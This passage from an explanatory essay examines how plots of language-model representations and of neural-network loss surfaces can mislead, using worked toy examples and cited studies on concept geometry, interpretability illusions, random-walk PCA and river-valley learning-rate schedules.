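Some of these shapes may come from patterns in text rather than from any calculation by the model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that this is enough to arrange the months in a circle in simple word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur together.

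We can see why with the four seasons. Suppose each season has a vector of length 1, and its dot product is 0.5 with each season next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one. PCA then gives these coordinates.

| Season | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

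The first two PCA directions place the seasons around a circle in the right order and account for 89 per cent of the variance. The third adds a ripple to the circle. PCA will put the circle first whenever neighbouring seasons are more alike than opposite ones.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The months still formed a circle when they removed the data on how often months occur with one another. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others. A handful of these seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the words for the numbers from one to seventeen were not.

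This explains how GPT-2 can have a month circle without being able to add months. The theory covers word embeddings, but larger models can also change their vectors to suit the context. For example, "May" is ambiguous, and when a prompt made clear that it meant the month, the months formed a more circular shape in later layers.

The character-count curve needs a different explanation, because the model has to calculate the count for each line. Gurnee and colleagues found that each important attention head in the first layer outputs vectors that lie almost along a straight line, and that the outputs of these heads add up to a curve. Heads in the next layer then make the count more accurate.

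But we can't tell from the ripples what the model uses this curve for. They appear whenever many points have to fit into a few dimensions with each point close to its neighbours and away from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues produced similar ripples in a simulation of 100 points in six dimensions, with no language model involved.

### Shapes that random vectors also make

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) claimed that models represent hierarchies of concepts using right angles. They studied the vectors that Gemma-2B, a small Google model, uses to score each possible next token. For each concept, they calculated a vector from the words that belong to it. Making animal words more likely shouldn't favour mammals over birds, so they predicted that the vector for "mammal" would equal the vector for "animal" plus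 a part at right angles to it. They also predicted that the vectors for four categories, such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, would form the corners of a tetrahedron. Their plots matched both predictions.

A tetrahedron was almost certain to appear. Any four points form a tetrahedron of some shape unless they lie in one plane, which is extremely unlikely in the model's 2,048 dimensions.

The LessWrong post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* reports running the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. It also reports replacing the model's vectors with random, untrained ones. The right angles and simplexes appeared in both cases. Joy and sadness also came out orthogonal, although the post argues that opposites should point in opposite directions. The conference version describes the original results as "trivially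 true in high-dimensional spaces".

One reason is that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a typical cosine of only 0.022. Park and colleagues also rescaled the vectors to have equal variance in every direction, which tends to bring the angles between them closer to 90 degrees.

Nested lists of words create right angles too. Take six words whose vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and put the first three in a meaningless group. The group's average vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The first word's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which differs from the average by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of this difference with the average is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so they are exactly orthogonal, just like "mammal" and "animal". (The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but averaging matches Park and colleagues'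 definition.)

The version Park and colleagues published in 2025 includes controls that bear on the objection, though they don't present it as a reply. In one control, they replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the right angles disappeared. The same replacement would also remove the right angles if the vectors were random. If a child and an unrelated parent are (1, 0) and (0, 1), subtracting the parent from the child gives (1, −1), which is 135 degrees from the parent.

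In another, much better control, the researchers calculated each concept's vector from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so the lists were no longer nested. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles disappeared, with cosines of around −0.2. (Averages of random vectors would give about −0.24 if the child concept had half as many words as its parent.) With the real vectors, the cosines stayed close to zero. The concept vectors also separated the remaining 30 per cent of the words from random words, but not after shuffling.

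Words for the same concept therefore share a direction in Gemma-2B, but the right angles in the original plots were weak evidence for this. Shuffling is also a stricter control than drawing new random vectors, because it keeps the uneven arrangement of the points and changes only their labels. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that some sparse-autoencoder features lie much closer together than they would if their geometry were random. This rules out random geometry as the explanation, but a trained model's vectors are rarely spread evenly anyway.

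Park and colleagues also tested their directions by intervening on the model. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the scores of reptiles relative to mammals by only −0.06. But they added it after the last layer, where its effect on the gap between two words' scores is just its dot product with the difference between the words' vectors, whatever the text. The test therefore confirms the measurements of the vectors but doesn't test how the rest of the network uses them.

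### Trying new data

BERT is a language model that Google introduced in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues chose a neuron from its final layer and read the sentences that activated the neuron most. The sentences from one dataset had an obvious pattern in common, but those from another dataset could share a different pattern. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that any collection of text covers.

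Suppose a neuron responds to the sum of how much a sentence is about sport and how many dates it contains. The sentences it responds to most strongly might all be about sport in a newspaper, and all be full of dates in a history book. Someone who read only one of these lists would confidently give the neuron a name that didn't fit the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets.

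*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found a similar problem with simplified versions of transformers. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar inputs but differed from them on new kinds of input. The tasks included code completion and matching brackets, where ([]) is correct and ([)] is not. The differences could arise if the simplification removes a direction that hardly varies in the familiar inputs. If the original model uses that direction only for brackets nested 20 deep, tests on brackets nested three deep won't show that it's missing.

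The character-count helix also fits less well outside its usual range. In the model examined in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a helix fitted the activation vectors with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. A neater shape doesn't necessarily make the model better at breaking lines, either. Researchers fine-tuned one version of the model to follow an ideal helix and another on the line-breaking task itself. On the shorter range, the helix fitted the first version better, with an R² of 0.93 compared with 0.73, but that version's average error in breaking lines was 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for the other.

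### When an intervention misleads

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can also mislead, because changing part of an activation vector can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use that part.

Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is −1 for Monday and 1 for Tuesday, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but the model would answer "Tuesday" if it were 1. A researcher who suspects that the direction (1, 1) represents the day takes Monday's vector, (−1, 0), and moves it along that direction until its dot product with (1, 1) matches Tuesday's. The result is (0, 1), and the model answers "Tuesday". The intervention seems to have succeeded, but the answer changed only because the second number became 1, which never happens in normal use.

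Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

Whoever is right about the definition, the danger is greatest when a computer searches for any direction that gives the desired output, because the search could find (1, 1). Feucht and colleagues used such a search to locate the calculation in layer 18, so that step is open to the objection. Their circles for ordinary addition are less vulnerable because the team chose them to match the totals in addition questions, not to change the model's answers, and the circles then also worked on calendar questions. Similarly, Engels and colleagues chose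 the weekday circle by looking at where the vectors lie.

It helps to compare the altered vectors with ones that occur naturally. In the example, the second number is 1 after the intervention but is never 1 otherwise, which should make the researcher suspicious.

### What the plot leaves out

A plot of the weekday ring can hide most of what varies. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that named both a time and a day. The ring lay along the second and third PCA directions. The time of day varied mainly along the first, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Someone who plotted only that plane might conclude that the model did not represent the time.

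Averaging also hides variation. A plot of one average vector for each weekday would look tidy without showing how much the individual vectors overlap. In ordinary web text, vectors for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the ring, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. Much of the scatter came from the rest of the sentence. When Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each text, one for each day, and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each, the scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius and seven clear clusters appeared.

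The 95 per cent for the character-count curve is also a share of the variance among averages. If individual vectors varied around those averages with nine times as much variance, all of it in other directions, the same six directions would hold only 9.5 per cent of the total variance.

A shape that accounts for only a small share of the variance can still matter, because directions with little variance can affect a model's predictions. The best test of whether the missing variance matters is to keep only the plotted directions and replace the rest of the vector with its average, as Engels and colleagues did with the weekday circle. If the model still answers correctly, the plotted directions are enough for the task at that layer. If its answers get much worse, the plot leaves out something the model uses, even if the shape looks clear.

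## Do pictures of the loss surface show how training works?

People often compare training to a ball rolling through hills and valleys. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss (the network's error, which training tries to lower) is the height of the surface at that point. Gradient descent moves the point downhill in steps, and the learning rate controls how long the steps are. A network may have millions of weights, but a drawing of the surface can show only two directions, so the picture depends heavily on which two the researcher chooses.

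### Making the plot

To draw the loss surface around a trained network with weights θ, a researcher chooses two directions, u and v, each a list of numbers as long as θ, and calculates the loss at θ + au + bv for a grid of values of a and b. A grid of 51 by 51 points requires 2,601 calculations, each normally over the whole training set. The result is a slice of the surface, which shows the correct loss only for the plane through θ that contains those two directions.

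Two networks that compute the same function can look different even when their slices are drawn to the same scale. Suppose a tiny network multiplies a positive number by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and should return the number unchanged. Its loss is (ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and the same output for every input. If we add 0.1 to each weight, the first network's product becomes 1.21 and its loss about 0.04, while the second's product becomes 2.02 and its loss about 1.04. On a plot, the second network would seem to sit in a much narrower valley.

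Li, Xu and colleagues address this problem in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017). They choose a random direction, then rescale its part for each filter (roughly, the weights that feed one neuron) to match that filter's length in the trained network. In the tiny network, this means changing each weight by 10 per cent instead of by 0.1. Both products then become 1.21, so the two valleys look the same.

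Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with small batches of examples per update and again with large ones. The small-batch solution seemed to lie in the wider valley when they trained without weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, but the large-batch solution seemed to when they added it. The small-batch solution made fewer errors on new images both times, even when its valley looked narrower. The apparent widths mostly reflected the size of the weights. After the correction for weight size, the differences in width were smaller, and solutions in wider valleys made fewer errors.

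The rescaled plots also matched how hard networks were to train. Image networks with 56 or 110 layers had smooth, bowl-shaped surfaces with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and jagged surfaces without them. Li and colleagues couldn't train a 156-layer network without these connections. However, *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that in some networks the values still become extremely large despite the rescaling, because limiting the change in the weights doesn't limit the change in a layer's outputs.

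### A bowl with ten ways down

Even a correctly scaled slice may not show the directions in which the loss falls. Suppose the network is at a point where the slope is zero, on a surface with 1,000 dimensions. The surface curves up along 990 perpendicular directions, with curvature 1, and down along the other ten, with curvature −1. Moving a distance t along a direction with curvature k changes the loss by kt²/2.

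The curvature along any other direction is a weighted average of these 1,000 curvatures, where the weights are the squares of the direction's coordinates. For a random direction, each square averages 1/1,000, so the curvature averages (990 − 10)/1,000 = 0.98, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The loss curves down along a random direction only if more than half of the direction's squared length lies in the ten dimensions with negative curvature, and the chance of that is less than one in 10¹⁴⁰. The plot will therefore show a round bowl, even though moving one unit along any of those ten dimensions would lower the loss by 0.5.

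This can happen even when downward directions are common. In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) simulated a flat spot with 1,000 directions curving up and 800 curving down, all equally strongly. Only about 0.5 per cent of 10,000 random slices showed a surface that rises one way and falls another.

Li and colleagues had warned about this themselves. A slice that looks like a bowl doesn't prove that the full surface is one, although if a slice shows a dip or a bump away from the centre, the full surface has one too. They calculated the strongest upward and downward curvatures at each point of their plots. Where the plots looked like bowls, the downward curvatures were tiny compared with the upward ones, so the plots of those networks left out no major downward curvature.

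### Looking along the strongest curvatures

Böttcher and Wheeler recommend choosing the directions in which the loss surface curves up and down most strongly. The full table of curvatures for a network with 855,770 weights would have over 700 billion entries, but a computer can find these directions without writing it out, by calculating how the slope changes along trial directions. It first finds the curvature that is largest in size, which is 5 if the curvatures are 5, 1 and −2. It then subtracts 5 from each, which gives 0, −4 and −7, and again finds the largest in size, −7. Adding 5 back gives −2, the strongest downward curvature.

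They tried this on two trained image networks. In ResNet-56, the strongest curvatures were 5,008 upwards and 16 downwards, and in DenseNet-121 they were 1,938 and 109. Random slices showed a bowl for both networks, while the chosen slices showed a way down. In DenseNet-121, moving a short distance along the way down reduced the loss on the training images to less than a tenth of its value at the centre. However, the loss on new images was large at that point, so the way down that training had missed didn't lead to a better network.

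In the example where ten directions curve down, a slice along the strongest curvatures would curve up with strength 1 in one direction and down with strength 1 in the other. It would look the same if only one direction curved down, or if 500 did. Random slices show the average curvature and slices along the strongest curvatures show the extremes, so neither kind shows how many directions curve down.

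### Saddle points and poor minima

Many people expect high-dimensional surfaces to have lots of saddle points, like the flat spot with ten ways down, and few poor minima, which are valleys that trap training well above the lowest loss. *Adventures in hyperspace* (2012), a blog post, illustrates this idea with a hiker who only walks uphill. In three dimensions the hiker may get stuck on a small hill, but in many dimensions there will "almost certainly" be a path to the highest point.

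The simplest argument uses a coin toss for whether the surface curves up or down in each direction at a flat spot. The spot is a minimum only if the surface curves up in every direction, which has a chance of 1/8 in three dimensions and about 1 in 10³⁰¹ in a thousand. But this assumes that the curvatures are independent and equally likely to be up or down, and it leaves out how high the flat spots are.

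A more careful version, which Böttcher and Wheeler attribute to Bray and Dean, takes into account the loss at each flat spot. On a certain kind of random surface, flat spots with a higher loss have a larger share of directions that curve down. Poor minima should therefore be rare, because a flat spot with a high loss almost always has at least one direction that curves down. Applying such results to neural networks requires simplifying assumptions, including that the weights, errors and data follow bell curves.

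A loss surface can have many dimensions and still have many poor minima. Suppose the loss is a sum of 1,000 separate terms, one for each weight, and each term has two valleys, with bottoms at heights 0 and 1, and a peak between them. Each weight then has three flat positions, so the surface has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ flat spots, of which 2¹⁰⁰⁰ are minima. Only about one flat spot in 10¹⁷⁶ is a minimum, so the first half of the claim holds. But a typical minimum has about half its weights in the higher valley and a loss of about 500, while the best has a loss of 0. Whether a network's surface has few poor minima depends on how its weights interact.

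### Smooth curves from random walks

Researchers also draw the path that the weights take during training. Random directions capture almost none of the path's movement, because they are nearly orthogonal to it. Li and colleagues used PCA to choose directions instead and found that two directions held between 40 and 90 per cent of the variation. They concluded that training paths are very low-dimensional and suggested that large, nearly convex (bowl-like) regions of the surface could explain this.

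But a path with no destination gives similar results. Here is a four-step path in four dimensions that turns at a right angle each time and never uses the same direction twice.

| Position | Coordinates | First PCA direction | Second PCA direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| After step 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| After step 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.54 |
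| After step 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| After step 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.44 |

In the plot, the points form a smooth U, and the two directions account for 84 per cent of the variance, even though the path uses all four dimensions equally.

A random walk in a very high-dimensional space is much like this, since its steps are nearly orthogonal. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for long walks with many more dimensions than steps, the k-th PCA direction accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61 per cent for the first direction and 15 per cent for the second. During the walk, the position along the first direction follows half a cosine wave, and the position along the second follows a whole one. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The curve is smooth because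 of PCA and the near-orthogonal steps, so its smoothness is not evidence that the walk was heading in a particular direction.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the training of ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. The two paths looked very similar, except that the first direction held more of the variance in training, which suggests a steady drift. The evidence for that drift is the extra variance in the first direction, since a random walk would also have 76 per cent of its variance in two directions.

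They also studied random walks in a bowl, where a ball gets a random push and a pull towards the bottom at each step. In very many dimensions the ball hardly ever comes near the lowest point, although a drawing would lead us to expect it to cross that point often. If each push has a length of about 1 and each pull covers 1 per cent of the distance to the bottom, the ball drifts out to a distance of about 7 and stays near that distance. The pushes are nearly at right angles to the line from the bottom to the ball, so they keep adding to its distance until the pull balances them.

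### Solutions that look separate

Two good solutions can look like separate valleys in a slice even when a path of low loss connects them. In the tiny network, the midpoint of the straight line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is (5.5, 0.55). The product of the weights there is about 3 and the loss is 4.1, so a plot along the line shows a high ridge. But if we raise the first weight from 1 to 10 and lower the second so that their product stays at 1, the loss remains zero along the whole path.

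Real networks have many more such equivalences, including different orderings of the same neurons, which may have spoiled Konda's blends. A ridge on the straight line between two solutions is therefore weak evidence that they are separate.

Networks that start from the same partly trained checkpoint can be much easier to combine. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) finished training a language model four times from one checkpoint, with different data each time, and averaged the four sets of weights. The averaged model beat the individual ones, as we would expect if they lay on different sides of one valley. A single longer run on all the data did better still. Because the four runs shared a starting point, this result doesn't show that independently trained networks lie in one valley.

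### The river valley

The most useful recent picture is a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along its floor. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed it to explain the odd results of a schedule that some language-model developers use. They raise the learning rate briefly, hold it constant for most of training, then lower it quickly at the end. The loss stays relatively high while the rate is constant and drops sharply when the rate is lowered, often ending below what a schedule that lowers the rate gradually throughout would reach.

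In this account, the loss is the height of the river plus the height of the weights above it. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly downstream, but the randomness of the training batches keeps pushing them up the sides. Lowering the rate lets them settle towards the river.

We can calculate this for a simple valley. The river starts at a height of 10 and falls by 0.1 per unit of distance. The sides rise in 100 other directions, each with a curvature of 1, and the measured slope in each direction has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Two runs start on the river and take 2,000 steps, one with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. Both then take 300 more steps at 0.01.

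| Run | River height after 2,000 steps | Average height above the river | Loss | Loss after 300 more steps at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 0.1 | 8.00 | 2.63 | 10.63 | 8.23 |
| Rate of 0.01 | 9.80 | 0.25 | 10.05 | 10.02 |

The faster run looks worse until its learning rate falls, but by then it has travelled ten times as far downstream as the slower run. A drawing of a valley with one pair of sides gives the right idea, but it understates the height above the river because each of the 100 steep directions adds to that height.

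Wen and colleagues proved similar results for a more general surface. They assume that the slope on the river points along the flattest direction, that all the other directions are clearly steeper, and that the river turns slowly. For the case with random noise, they also assume that the river is straight.

They then tested the picture on a version of GPT-2. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant phase, but fell smoothly along a straight line from the start of the final phase to its end. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) found the same shapes in another language model and a small image network.

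The dip is evidence of steep sides, but it could appear without a river. When training is noisy in any bowl, two checkpoints taken far apart in time lie in nearly unrelated directions from the bottom, so their midpoint is only about half as high above the bottom as they are. Experiments that separate steep directions from flat ones are more informative. Wen and colleagues cite one by Song and colleagues, in which training slowed down when each update kept only the part along the steepest directions. We would expect this if most lasting progress is along the river.

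Wen and colleagues suggest that the steepness comes from unpredictable words. In their toy language, each city has its own mix of residents' names, and the steepness for a city is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. The steepness is about 0.02 if 99 per cent of residents share one name and the rest share another, and 0.5 if the two names are equally common. Uncertain choices therefore form the steep sides, and the model can learn near-certain facts along the river. But Belloni and colleagues' image network doesn't predict words, so unpredictable words can't be the whole explanation.

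### Predictions from the river valley

Wen and colleagues used their account to design a new learning-rate schedule. Developers who want a finished model partway through training usually lower the learning rate to make one, then resume from the checkpoint saved before the rate fell. If the weights keep moving downstream while the rate is falling, going back wastes that progress. Wen and colleagues continued from the finished model instead and got a lower loss for the same amount of computation, in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

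The account also predicts that the height above the river falls in proportion to the learning rate. Dremov and colleagues lowered the learning rate along curves of several different shapes, and the model's perplexity on new text followed roughly the same shapes. The best final results came from curves that balanced further exploration against settling down.

Averaging the weights over many steps should also cancel much of the bouncing, without lowering the learning rate. *Through the River* (2025) uses the valley to explain why one such training method works. According to *AMUSE* (2026), later research found that, with a suitable setting, the averaged weights follow the river throughout training. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that, in a bowl, averaging helps only if it covers many more steps than the weights take to reach a position on the sides unrelated to where they started.

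*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the account to momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones. It predicts that momentum allows a higher learning rate and so faster movement downstream, and reports that results on artificial surfaces and language models matched this prediction.

Other successes are less specific to the river. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that dividing the learning rate by 16 and using batches 16 times as large gave nearly identical loss curves. The simple valley gives the same result. Larger batches have less noise, which lowers the height above the river, and they require fewer steps for the same amount of text, which slows progress downstream as much as the lower learning rate does. But the paper predicted the match from the ratio of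 learning rate to batch size, so a general theory of noise may be enough to explain it.

The original loss curve has another possible explanation. According to Belloni and colleagues, Schaipp and colleagues found that a standard mathematical bound for convex surfaces closely matches the curve without any special assumptions about neural networks. To test whether this was plausible, Belloni and colleagues sampled points and found that at nearly every one, the downhill direction pointed at least partly towards the final weights, as it would on a convex surface. The two explanations are compatible, because the simple valley with 100 steep directions is itself convex.

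Belloni and colleagues also offer two pieces of evidence that training moves in different directions in the constant and final phases. First, the main direction of movement was steeper early in the final phase than late in the constant phase, which fits a descent down the valley's sides. Second, the first PCA direction accounted for at least about 40 per cent of the variance in each phase, which they take as a sign of one main direction of movement. This second piece of evidence is much weaker, because the first PCA direction would account for 61 per cent of the variance in a random walk.
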